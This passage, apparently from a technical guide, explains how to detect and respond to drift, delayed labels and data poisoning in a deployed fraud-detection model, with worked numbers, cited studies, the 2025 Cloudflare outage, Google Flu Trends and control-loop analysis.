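A low average error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5 of the 100 daily payments come from cardholders in one country, and their error rate rises from 5 to 35 percent. The overall rate rises only to 6.5 percent, which is still below a monitor's 7 percent alarm threshold. In the Toronto hospital study, changes in testing similarly caused most of their harm in particular groups of patients.

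A separate monitor for these cardholders would need only about 20 labels by the Hoeffding bound, because the increase is so large. At five labels a day, collecting them takes four days, plus the label delay. But a company that monitors 20 such groups at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the groups are independent. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, it can test each group at the 0.25 percent level, which raises the requirement to 39 labels, or eight days. The longer wait seems reasonable for catching large increases. Even without this correction, detecting an increase to 12 percent in the same group would take 600 labels, or 120 days.

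The choice of loss can also hide harm. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models ranked patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual frequencies. A monitor that tracked only ranking would have missed this. Guan and colleagues also review a remedy that tracks calibration error in an adaptive window and recalibrates the model on the most recent stable data. However, no error monitor can reveal the harm in a feedback loop that makes the model's predictions come true.

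### A running average or a recent window

An average over a long period can also hide a recent failure. When the data keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average expected loss since monitoring began. If the fraud screen has a 5 percent error rate for 300 days, with 30,000 labels, and the rate then jumps to 12 percent, the running average needs another 12,000 labels to reach 7 percent. At 100 labels a day, that takes 120 days on top of the label delay, so a two-week fraud campaign would never trigger an alarm.

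The error rate in a window of the latest 1,000 labels would pass 7 percent after about 290 new labels. But 1,000 labels are too few to confirm a small increase. By the Hoeffding bound, the observed rate would have to reach almost 11 percent before the company could be confident that the true rate exceeds 7 percent. Moving the window forward each day also brings back the problem of repeated testing. A running average is therefore better for detecting small, lasting increases, and a recent window is better for detecting sudden, large ones.

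Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to combine long and short periods. The company starts a new test every day, keeps the old ones running, and raises an alarm as soon as any of them does. One of the tests will then have started close to the change, so old data won't dilute its result. The guarantee is weaker, because it now covers only the average time until a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ days, or 20 days when δ = 5 percent. To guarantee an average of 1,000 days, the betting test would have to reach €1,000 instead of €20. That takes about 460 labels instead of 200, so the company would detect the change on about day 65 instead of day 62.

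## Detecting failure when outcomes are late or missing

To measure its error rate, a company has to know which of its decisions were wrong, but it often finds out late or never. It can pay to obtain some of the missing outcomes, or it can look for signs of failure in the inputs and scores it already has. Paying gives stronger evidence but costs money every day. Watching the inputs is cheap, but it works only under assumptions that the company cannot confirm from the inputs.

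### Why outcomes are missing

Some outcomes do arrive, but late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real fraud detection system blocked 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days to block.

Estimates based on the first outcomes to arrive can be wrong if the share that arrives early changes. Suppose the fraud screen misses 50 frauds a day, and 30 percent of them surface within a day. The company knows of 15 and can estimate the total as 15/0.3 = 50. If fraudsters switch to small charges that cardholders tend to overlook, perhaps only 10 percent surface within a day. The company would see 5 frauds and, still dividing by 0.3, estimate about 17, although the screen still misses 50.

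Other outcomes are missing because finding them takes too much work. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank's few investigators can check only a limited number of alerts.

The company can't observe the remaining outcomes because of its own decisions. A declined payment never leads to a dispute, so the company can't use disputes to count the 300 genuine payments the example screen declines each day. Lenders likewise can't observe whether rejected applicants would have defaulted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports researchers' finding that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants. Learning only from accepted cases can also make a model overconfident. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*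 (2026), all the accepted cases have the same outcome, so retraining on them pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, express delay and selection in one formula. The outcome of case k is visible at time t if

1[k + Δ ≤ t] · A = 1,

where Δ is the delay, the bracket equals 1 once the delay has passed, and A equals 1 if anyone ever obtains the outcome. If neither Δ nor A depends on the model or the outcome, the measured error rate is only out of date. If A depends on the model's decision, the measured rate is biased, and waiting longer does not help.

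### A random sample of cases

The direct remedy is to obtain outcomes for a small random sample. The screen declines 450 payments each day, of which 150 are fraudulent. If the company instead approves a random 2 percent of those 450, it lets through about nine payments a day, including about three frauds.

- The three frauds cost €300.
- Approving the six genuine payments saves €30.
- The net cost is €270 a day, or about €99,000 a year.

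After the label delay, this yields about 270 outcomes a month, enough to estimate the share of fraud among declined payments to within about six percentage points and to notice a fall from 33 to 17 percent. The company should draw the sample by card rather than by payment, because otherwise a fraudster could retry until a payment got through. Excluding large payments would make the sample cheaper but leave the company without evidence about them.

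Asking cardholders to confirm declined payments costs less, but the people who answer are not a random sample, and silence doesn't prove fraud.

Staff can investigate a random sample of approved payments at once, so that the company learns their outcomes sooner than it otherwise would. But fraud is so rare that 500 random reviews a day would find only one missed fraud every four days. The company could instead review one in ten payments just below the cutoff and one in 1,000 of the others, counting each fraud found as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. This finds more fraud for the same work, but a single fraud found in the second group would change the estimate a lot.

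Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated such audits on public fraud data. The system approved payments automatically only where past audits showed the risk was low enough, and sent cases without that evidence to analysts. With labels delayed by three days, the share of online purchases that analysts had to review depended on the audit rate as follows.

| Audit rate | Share of payments reviewed |
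|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With few audits, the system lacked the evidence to approve many payments by itself. Above an audit rate of 10 percent, the extra audits added more reviews than the extra automation removed, although analysts still reviewed far fewer payments than they would have without automation. The best audit rate will differ elsewhere, since nearly 4 percent of these purchases were fraudulent, about 18 times the fraud rate in the running example. Auditing 10 percent of the example's payments would require almost 10,000 reviews a day.

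Audits also go out of date. On one day in Deng's simulation, the company had 6,643 audits, which were 15 days old on average and had found 85 frauds. These gave an upper limit of 1.906 percent for the fraud rate, just under the permitted 2 percent. That supports automatic approval only if the rate has since risen by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. The company has to assume this, because old audits cannot confirm it.

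### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Without recent outcomes, a monitor can use only the inputs X and quantities calculated from them, such as scores. Let R be the set of input samples on which a test raises an alarm, and let α be the test's maximum false alarm rate, so that Pr(R) ≤ α before the change.

1. If P(X) stays the same, input samples are exactly as likely after the change as before.
2. So Pr(R) after the change equals Pr(R) before it, which is at most α.

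The test therefore raises an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate, even if every decision has become wrong. More data or a more advanced test does not help. Deng proves a related result for companies that also have older labels. If current outcomes may differ from past ones in any way, the same records are consistent with current error rates of both 0 and 100 percent.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that real concept drift often leaves some trace in the inputs, which is all a monitor can use until the labels arrive. For instance, when fraudsters move to small gift-card purchases, the number of such purchases might rise from 900 to 1,000 a day. With random variation of about 30 a day, the rise would stand out to someone watching that category. But a company that watched 1,000 categories this closely would get more than one false alarm a day by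 chance. It also couldn't tell from the count alone whether the extra purchases were fraud or ordinary gifts.

Every label-free method therefore needs an assumption that connects the inputs to errors.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs | How far the inputs have moved | Larger movements do more harm |
| Averaging the model's probabilities | How many errors the model expects to make | The probabilities are still correct |
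| Reweighting old labelled cases | Errors on old cases, weighted to match the new mix | P(Y\|X) is unchanged, and the old data include every kind of new case |
| Disagreement between models | Whether equally good models now give different answers | P(Y\|X) is unchanged, and disagreement rises with errors |
| Estimating errors | How many decisions a second model expects to be wrong | The second model's false warnings do not become more common |
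| Counterfactual testing | Errors on old cases altered to resemble current ones | Engineers know what changed in the data pipeline, and otherwise similar cases still have the same outcomes |

Prati and de Faria use the model's probabilities as temporary outcomes. They first recalibrate the scores on known outcomes, then count a payment with a 2 percent probability of fraud as 0.02 frauds until its real outcome arrives. In some of their tests on real data, this recovered the correct recall (the share of positive cases the model catches) but only partly corrected precision. The method would fail on the new gift-card fraud if the model gave each of the 100 fraudulent purchases a probability of 0.1 percent, because together they would count as 0.1 frauds.

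### Comparing input distributions

A common way to compare inputs is the population stability index. Engineers divide a feature into bins, calculate the share of cases in each bin for an old and a new period, and add up

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share/old share).

If payments in shops and online payments go from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is

0.1 · ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 · ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

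The index is the same whichever group grows. In the earlier example, the screen gets 0.1 percent of shop payments and 0.6 percent of online payments wrong. The overall error rate falls from 0.35 to 0.30 percent if shop payments grow to 60 percent of the total, but rises to 0.40 percent if online payments do. Because its formula contains no losses, the index can't show whether performance has improved or deteriorated.

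It can also rank a harmless change above a harmful one. The shift from 50 to 90 percent shop payments, which more than halved the error rate, has an index of 0.88. The rise in gift-card purchases from 900 to 1,000 a day has an index of about 0.0001, although it raised the daily cost of errors by €10,000.

Replacing the index with a significance test doesn't solve this. With 100,000 payments, even a shift from 50/50 to 51/49 is more than six standard errors, so the test would almost certainly detect it.

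Checking each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. If 10 percent of payments are large and 10 percent are foreign, both shares can stay the same while nearly all the large payments become foreign. Comparing whole payments could detect this change but wouldn't show whether it was harmful.

### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on unfamiliar cases. Suppose all fraudulent payments in the training data were both large and foreign, and all genuine payments were neither. A model that declines large payments and one that declines foreign payments would agree on all of these payments. When small foreign payments start to arrive, the models disagree, so at least one of them must be wrong. Disagreement therefore indicates that the training data no longer determine the right answer.

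In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor called D3M on this idea. The last layer of their neural network produces a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one.

1. Take many small samples of familiar cases. For each sample, draw alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model.
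2. Calculate the same rate for a batch of new, unlabelled cases.
3. Raise an alarm if the new rate is higher than, for example, 90 percent of the recorded rates.

The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M and seven other methods each detected on three datasets where the model was known to get worse. One of the seven, Detectron, trains new models to agree with the deployed one on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. Another trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

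| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M was competitive with Detectron but not consistently better. Its results varied greatly between runs. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, and it detected fewer shifts with 20 patients than with 10. Its main advantage is that it needs neither the original training data nor any new training once the model is in use.

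Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test whether D3M raises alarms over harmless change. A model trained on data from before 2018 hardly deteriorated in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on increasingly older groups, its performance fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift. Even under that assumption, an idealized version can fail no matter how many cases it is given, because it tracks only the highest rate at which any alternative model disagrees with the deployed one. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 5 percent of old cases and 1 percent of new ones, while another disagrees on none of the old cases and 4 percent of the new ones. The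 highest rate falls from 5 to 4 percent, which hides the second model's rise from 0 to 4 percent. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives can then match its accuracy while disagreeing with it on old cases.

Disagreement between models can also be a false alarm. When new cases lie far from the old ones, an alternative model may disagree with the deployed model even though the deployed model still judges them correctly.

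### Estimating errors with a second model

A company can train a second model to predict where the first one will be wrong, instead of looking for disagreement. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test to data without labels.

The second model only needs to separate most large errors from small ones; it doesn't have to be accurate for every case. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 labelled decisions, 40 of them wrong and 10 right. In use, it flags 90 of every 1,000 decisions. If there are still at most 10 false warnings per 1,000, at least 80 of the flagged decisions must be wrong, up from 40. The monitor raises an alarm once the increase is too large to be explained by chance.

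The guarantee against false alarms holds only if false warnings do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in about half the cases they tested. In the others, false warnings often rose by less than one percentage point, an increase the researchers consider very small. For the fraud screen, a rise of one percentage point would be large, because on 100,000 payments a day it would add 1,000 false warnings, almost three times the normal number of errors.

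The experiments compared the method with a simpler one that averages the estimated errors. In four datasets, shifts were created by removing most of one group from the training data and gradually reintroducing it during use. The experiments also used US census data from 2014 to 2018, with models trained on data from one state predicting incomes in the others.

| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
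|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts | Counting likely errors | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts | Averaging estimated errors | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Counting likely errors | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Averaging estimated errors | 1% | 19% |

Counting likely errors worked better on both kinds of data, but it missed half of the harmful shifts between states and years. Some of the missed shifts were probably minor, because the study treated any rise in error as harmful. The artificial shifts also suit the method because they involve groups on which the model is already weak. A second model can learn to recognize such groups, but not a kind of error that has never occurred.

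Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron on health survey data. With about 8,600 new cases, Detectron detected 98 percent of the harmful shifts, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74 percent, with 4 percent false alarms. With 100 cases and no shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 tests. A company might accept this many false alarms if it only looks at a dashboard after each one, but not if it stops its system every time.

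### Testing old data under current conditions

A change in the inputs can come from a change in the population, a fault in the software that records the data, or both. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded activity falls if customers listen less, but also if the software fails to match customers to their listening records and enters zeros. Customers are more likely to leave only in the first case.

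Standard methods each assume one kind of change. Importance weighting gives old labelled cases more weight if similar cases are now more common, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome, which suits a recording fault. The table gives their average errors in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

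| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity was recorded as zero for half the cases | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes occurred, either method was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both the data faults and the population change in old data with known outcomes. Engineers first introduce the faults they have found in the current data, such as missing records at the same rate. They then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only features that the faults did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

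When the earlier merchant's 2,000 daily payments start to arrive in cents, the company could multiply that merchant's amounts in last month's data by 100 and rerun the screen. If the screen declined nearly all of these payments, the estimated error rate would rise from 0.35 to about 2.35 percent. The company would have this estimate the same day.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets and on three cases that unfold over time (music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans), adding simulated faults to all of them. With missing data, the method's average error on the 12 datasets was 2.6 points of F1 (on a scale of 100), compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change and 12.2 for optimal transport. For music subscriptions, its error was 6.8 points, against 9.9 for importance weighting, the best of the three alternatives. For loans, assuming no change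 worked best, with an error of 2.9 points compared with the method's 3.4.

In a 12-week illustration with the music service, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled from the week before, for unknown reasons, even without the simulated faults. A method that borrows old outcomes can miss this kind of change, and the real outcomes became available only after 37 days.

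The main experiments also assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. When four faults occurred together, the estimates became less accurate as engineers recognized fewer of them. A company with poor records of its data pipeline would therefore gain less.

None of these three studies compares its method with the other two, so the choice depends on what a company needs. Counterfactual testing best suits a known recording fault because it estimates the size of the damage. Estimating errors suits a continuous alarm, provided the model tends to fail in familiar ways. D3M is worth trying when the inputs are images or the company can't keep its training data. For the fraud screen, the random sample should come first because it alone of these options can detect a new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary shopping.

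Weekly retraining makes the label-free methods harder to maintain. D3M has to recalculate its normal disagreement rates for each new model, and the second model has to learn the new model's errors. The company would need to keep some labelled payments out of training for this, because a model makes fewer errors on data it was trained on. Those payments would also be at least a month old.

### Slow change

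A monitor compares new data with a reference, and whether it can detect slow change depends on which reference it uses. Suppose the average payment amount rises by 0.2 standard deviations a month, and the monitor raises an alarm when the difference from the reference reaches 0.5.

| Months since the start | Compared with the previous month | Compared with the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
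| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The rolling reference never raises an alarm, because each month's change becomes part of the next month's baseline. The fixed reference raises one in month three. If a roughly bell-shaped feature shifts by 0.2 standard deviations each month, the stability index would stay at about 0.04 with a rolling reference. An attacker who poisons the data slowly would also go undetected with a rolling reference.

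A fixed reference has the opposite problem. If amounts rise only because of inflation, they will never return to their old level, so the alarm will continue even though the screen may work as well as before. Staff who see the same alarm every day will probably start to ignore it. Using both references is better, with the rolling one for sudden changes and the fixed one for slow ones. The company should replace the fixed reference only after labelled data confirm that the screen still works, because replacing it automatically would turn it into a rolling one.

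Even a fixed reference misses drift that is small compared with normal variation. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied this limit in four simulated walking robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors flagged unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the readings and tested 16 rates of growth.

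Each detector had a fairly sharp threshold: it almost never detected drift slower than a certain rate and almost always detected faster drift. For one robot, the threshold varied more than tenfold depending on the detector's settings, and a single formula fitted to all the robots predicted it poorly. More accurate neural networks did not lower the threshold, because the detectors measured errors relative to the errors' normal variation.

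None of the detectors flagged drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle, at any strength. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out. That can't be the whole explanation, because one detector used squared errors without averaging them over time, and squared errors do not cancel. The comparison was also uneven, because at the same nominal rate the steadily growing drift ended up 700 times as large as the peak of the cyclical drift. Some cycles may therefore have been too weak to detect.

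One single-legged hopping robot often fell before any detector reacted. At one drift rate it fell after 25 steps on average, while a detector needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift, but the result still illustrates that a system can fail before its monitor has collected enough data to detect the problem.

These thresholds come from simulated robots with simple prediction networks and artificial drift, so they don't apply to payments. A company can measure its own thresholds by adding slow artificial drift to past data and finding the slowest drift its monitor detects. It should do this separately for each important type of payment, because normal variation differs between them.

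## Finding the cause of an alarm and controlling the system

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but the company still has to find out what. After real drift, the model usually needs to learn from the new data. After poisoning, engineers have to stop retraining, set the suspect data aside and restore an earlier model. After a context change, the model may be sound, but the company may have to restrict or stop its use.

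The wrong response to an alarm can make the problem worse. Retraining on poisoned data completes the attack, because false examples affect a model only when it learns from them. Freezing the model during real drift leaves it making outdated decisions. AI data security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners lists maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks, with mitigations for each.

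### What the wrong response costs

In the earlier voucher example, 20 of 1,000 daily purchases were fraudulent, and the screen approved them all. Suppose recorded fraud now rises to 100 a day, which could have three explanations:

- Fraudsters have discovered vouchers, and all 100 frauds are real.
- Someone is filing 80 false disputes a day so that the screen will start declining a shop's customers.
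- A large bank has added a button to its app that files a fraud dispute when a customer doesn't recognize a payment, and 80 customers a day have forgotten what they bought.

If engineers retrain the model on the latest labelled week, it will estimate a 10 percent chance of fraud, which is above the 4.8 percent cutoff, and decline every voucher purchase. If they freeze the model, it will keep approving these purchases. The table gives the daily cost of each response, assuming the company recovers the money from false and mistaken disputes.

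| Cause | Retrain | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Real fraud | €4,500 | €10,000 |
| False disputes | €4,900 | €2,000 |
| New button in the bank's app | €4,900 | €2,000 |

Freezing by mistake costs an extra €5,500 a day, and retraining by mistake costs an extra €2,900. If q is the probability that the fraud is real, retraining is cheaper on average when 5,500 · q > 2,900 · (1 − q), which means q is above about 35 percent. This calculation leaves out later effects. An attacker who succeeds against one shop may try others, and a company that has frozen its model can still retrain it next week.

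Asking cardholders to confirm voucher purchases would give the company time to investigate. If each confirmation costs €1 in effort and lost sales and the check stops nearly all the fraud, it costs about €1,000 a day, whatever caused the alarm. The company should also pause routine retraining during the investigation because, even with a 90-day window, the false disputes would push the recorded fraud rate above the cutoff after about a month.

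### Evidence that separates the causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the company's records.

| Evidence | Real fraud | False disputes | New button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | May follow small test payments | May start at any time | Starts with the app's release |
| Affected purchases | Vouchers that are easy to resell, at many shops | The shop the attacker wants to harm | Purchases of many kinds |
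| Source accounts | Cards with long, ordinary histories | New or linked cards that dispute repeatedly | Ordinary cards from one bank |
| Software and policy changes | None that fits | None that fits | The app update |
| Reference model, checked against verified outcomes | Scores vouchers too low | Still accurate | Still accurate |

Suppose recorded fraud rose within two days in early March, which fits all three explanations. The additional disputes all concern one shop, so the bank's button is an unlikely cause. They come from 400 cards, nearly all issued since January, and each card has a disputed purchase about every five days. That is unusual for stolen cards, because a bank normally replaces a card after the first fraud. The company recorded no change in its software or dispute rules that fits the timing.

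The reference model, frozen in January, gives the voucher purchases an average score of 2 percent, while a trial model trained on the latest week gives them 10 percent. To see which is right, staff choose 200 voucher purchases at random. They check which phone redeemed each voucher rather than call the cardholders, because a dishonest cardholder would repeat the lie. In 196 cases, the cardholder had used the phone for a long time. The other four cases are suspicious, which matches the reference model's 2 percent. If 10 percent of the purchases were fraudulent, staff should have found about 20 suspicious cases, and would rarely have found fewer than 12.

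False disputes are now the best explanation by far. The company should keep retraining off, move the disputes from the 400 cards out of the training data, and restore the last model trained before those disputes arrived. It can retrain on the remaining data later to keep the model current with other changes.

Real cases may be less clear. A patient attacker could use older cards and spread the disputes over many shops, and a real fraud wave could coincide with false disputes. In their review of monitoring studies, Leest and colleagues note that a failed data check can point to broken software or to poisoning, so it doesn't settle the cause either. Even a confirmed fault may not have caused the alarm. In their work on counterfactual testing, Leest and colleagues explain that losing a whole group of inputs may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating another input can do serious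 damage.

### A software fault that looked like an attack

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of a failure that its engineers at first misdiagnosed. The company carries and protects traffic for many websites, and one of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, Cloudflare refreshes the file that lists the model's input features so that the model can react to new kinds of bots.

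On November 18, 2025, at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions of a database. The query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28.

Only part of the database had received the change, so each refresh could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, also went down by coincidence. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

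The permission change came 23 minutes before the first errors, so a search of recent changes could have found it early. But a large company makes many changes a day, and timing alone would not have singled this one out. Stopping updates and restoring the last good version worked, and would also have been right if an attacker had corrupted the file. When a failure is sudden and severe, it therefore makes sense to do this before anyone knows the cause, as long as the previous version is recent. Restoring the old model would not help against a new fraud method, which it would miss too.

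### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It was meant to anticipate the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrived about two weeks late. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to the start of September 2013, and in the 2011–2012 flu season they were too high by more than 50 percent.

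Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues considered several causes in their analysis of these errors. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to comments on that analysis, they stress that the problems are not inherent to big data.

The original Google Flu Trends model was probably weak from the start. Google chose its search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms would match by chance. Its developers had to remove seasonal searches, such as those about high school basketball. The model partly tracked winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year and then changed little until October 2013.

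User behavior may also have contributed. The most common explanation for the 2012–2013 error was that alarming news reports led healthy people to search for flu. But a panic in one season cannot explain two years of high estimates, and the revised model had performed adequately during earlier panics over bird flu and swine flu.

Lazer and colleagues considered changes to Google's search service a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

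Anyone can type a search, so manipulation is possible in principle, and political campaigns had already tried to make topics trend on Twitter. The researchers found no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends.

The role of the search changes remained unproved. Google never documented the 45 search terms in the model, and the examples it released appeared misleading. Outsiders had only a public tool that provided national data, although Google had built the model from regional data. They could show that certain searches correlated with the errors, but not that the new features had caused those searches. Google could have tested this by switching the suggestions off for a random group of users and comparing their searches with everyone else's.

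The estimates could have been much better even without a settled diagnosis. One week's error helped predict the next. In the test period, Google Flu Trends was off by 0.49 percentage points on average, and a projection from older CDC data was off by 0.31. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. Recalibration worked because the CDC's figures arrived quickly and did not depend on the searches. The fraud screen has no such independent source, so correcting it depends more on the diagnosis.

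### The control loop

Safety engineers analyze such systems as control loops. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the engineer Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, describes a controller that gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it, usually through sensors. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", its picture of the process, which can be wrong because feedback is missing, incorrect or late. If an aircraft's control software registers a descent when the aircraft is climbing, the software may give a dangerous command even though it works as designed.

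In the fraud example, the process is the stream of payments. The sensors are disputes, audits and daily counts, and the controller is the retraining program and the staff who supervise it. The controller's commands include retraining, releasing and restoring a model. Its information about fraud comes mainly from disputes, so that information is at least 30 days out of date.

Most systems contain several such loops, one above another. In an aircraft, for example, the automation controls the physical parts and the flight crew controls the automation. Drawing the loops can expose gaps, such as important feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it. At the payment company, staff who handle disputes might notice the same 400 cards week after week but have no way to stop the retraining.

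Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each has a counterpart in the fraud screen.

| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Nobody retrains the model after fraudsters switch to gift cards |
| The command itself is unsafe | Engineers retrain on false disputes |
| The command comes too early or too late | Staff restore the old model a month after the false disputes began to affect decisions |
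| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Retraining stays frozen long after the attack has ended |

This analysis can find problems that testing each part separately would miss. The dispute desk can record false disputes correctly and the retraining program can fit them correctly, yet together they produce a bad model. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, warns that such a diagram is always incomplete, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people mistake a passed analysis for proof that the system is safe. For example, a payment company's diagram would probably not have included a button in another company's app.

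### Controls and their places in the loop

| Control | Place in the loop | In the fraud screen |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate | Check before a command takes effect | A retrained model must pass set tests before it replaces the current one |
| Trial beside the live model | Sensor | A candidate model scores real payments, but the current model decides |
| Staged release | Limit on a command's reach | The candidate at first decides 5 percent of payments |
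| Limits on update size and data share | Limits on a command's strength and on its inputs | Large changes in decisions need approval, and no merchant may supply too much of the training data |
| Reference model | Independent sensor and possible replacement | A frozen model scores the same payments |
| Rollback | Corrective command | Engineers restore an earlier model |
| Fallback rule | Command for when the model fails | A simple rule decides without the model |
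| Human authority to stop | Controller above the others | Someone on duty can halt retraining or automatic declines |

Running a candidate model beside the live one costs little, but it provides evidence only about payments that the live model approves. If the candidate would decline one of these, the company finds out about a month later which model was right. Payments that the live model declines have no outcomes, so the trial cannot show what new fraud the candidate would let in unless the company also approves a small random sample of those payments.

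Staged release limits the damage from errors that show up quickly. Suppose a faulty candidate wrongly declines 2 percent of payments. With a 5 percent share of traffic, it would wrongly decline 100 payments a day instead of 2,000, and the jump above the usual 22 or so declines would be obvious the same day. Missed fraud takes longer to notice. If the candidate missed twice as much fraud as the current model, its 5 percent share would contain about five missed frauds a day instead of 2.5, and the company would learn of them only after 30 days. By then, weekly retraining would have produced four newer models. To test for missed fraud in live use, the company would have to release models less often.

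A limit on update size can block a necessary correction as well as an attack. If an update may change the decision on at most 0.1 percent of payments, or 100 a day, the company cannot start declining 1,000 risky gift-card purchases. Reviewing a large change is better than rejecting it automatically. Limiting each source's share of the data interferes less with adaptation and, for a simple centroid detector, bounds the expected damage.

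Cloudflare's outage shows that the location of a check matters. Its software had a limit of 200 features, but the check ran on the machines that used the file, and they crashed instead of keeping the previous version. A gate before distribution could have rejected the file. Cloudflare has since completed a program of safer configuration changes and emergency procedures that it says would have prevented the outage. But according to Cloudflare (2026), a change made under the same program, meant to automate a risky manual task, caused another outage on February 20, 2026. Changes to the controls therefore need to pass through a gate as well.

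A rollback has to cover the training data as well as the model. If the payment company restores last month's model but leaves the false disputes in the training window, the weekly retraining will bring the problem back. Restoring an old model doesn't help when the inputs have changed. If a merchant now sends amounts in cents, an older model trained on amounts in euros will produce errors too.

The company needs to choose its fallback rule in advance, because the default may be harmful. During Cloudflare's outage, older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors. If the fraud screen failed, approving every payment would cost €20,000 a day, about €560 an hour more than normal, while declining every payment would block 99,800 genuine ones a day and cost €499,000. Approving everything is therefore the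 better rule for a short failure, perhaps with a limit on large payments, although fraudsters who noticed could quickly raise the cost.

Giving someone authority to stop the system is useful only if they get the right feedback in time and can act without a long approval process. At a payment company, the person on duty should be able to pause retraining immediately, since the model's performance drops little in a few days without it. Stopping automatic declines does more harm, so the company should decide beforehand when to do it.

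### Small losses that pass the gate

An update gate can apply its rule correctly to every update and still let the system deteriorate. Suppose the fraud screen catches 75 percent of fraud, and the gate accepts any new model whose catch rate is at most one percentage point below that of the model it replaces. After ten updates, the screen may catch only 65 percent. It would then miss 20 more frauds a day, costing €2,000, although no single update added more than €200 to the daily cost.

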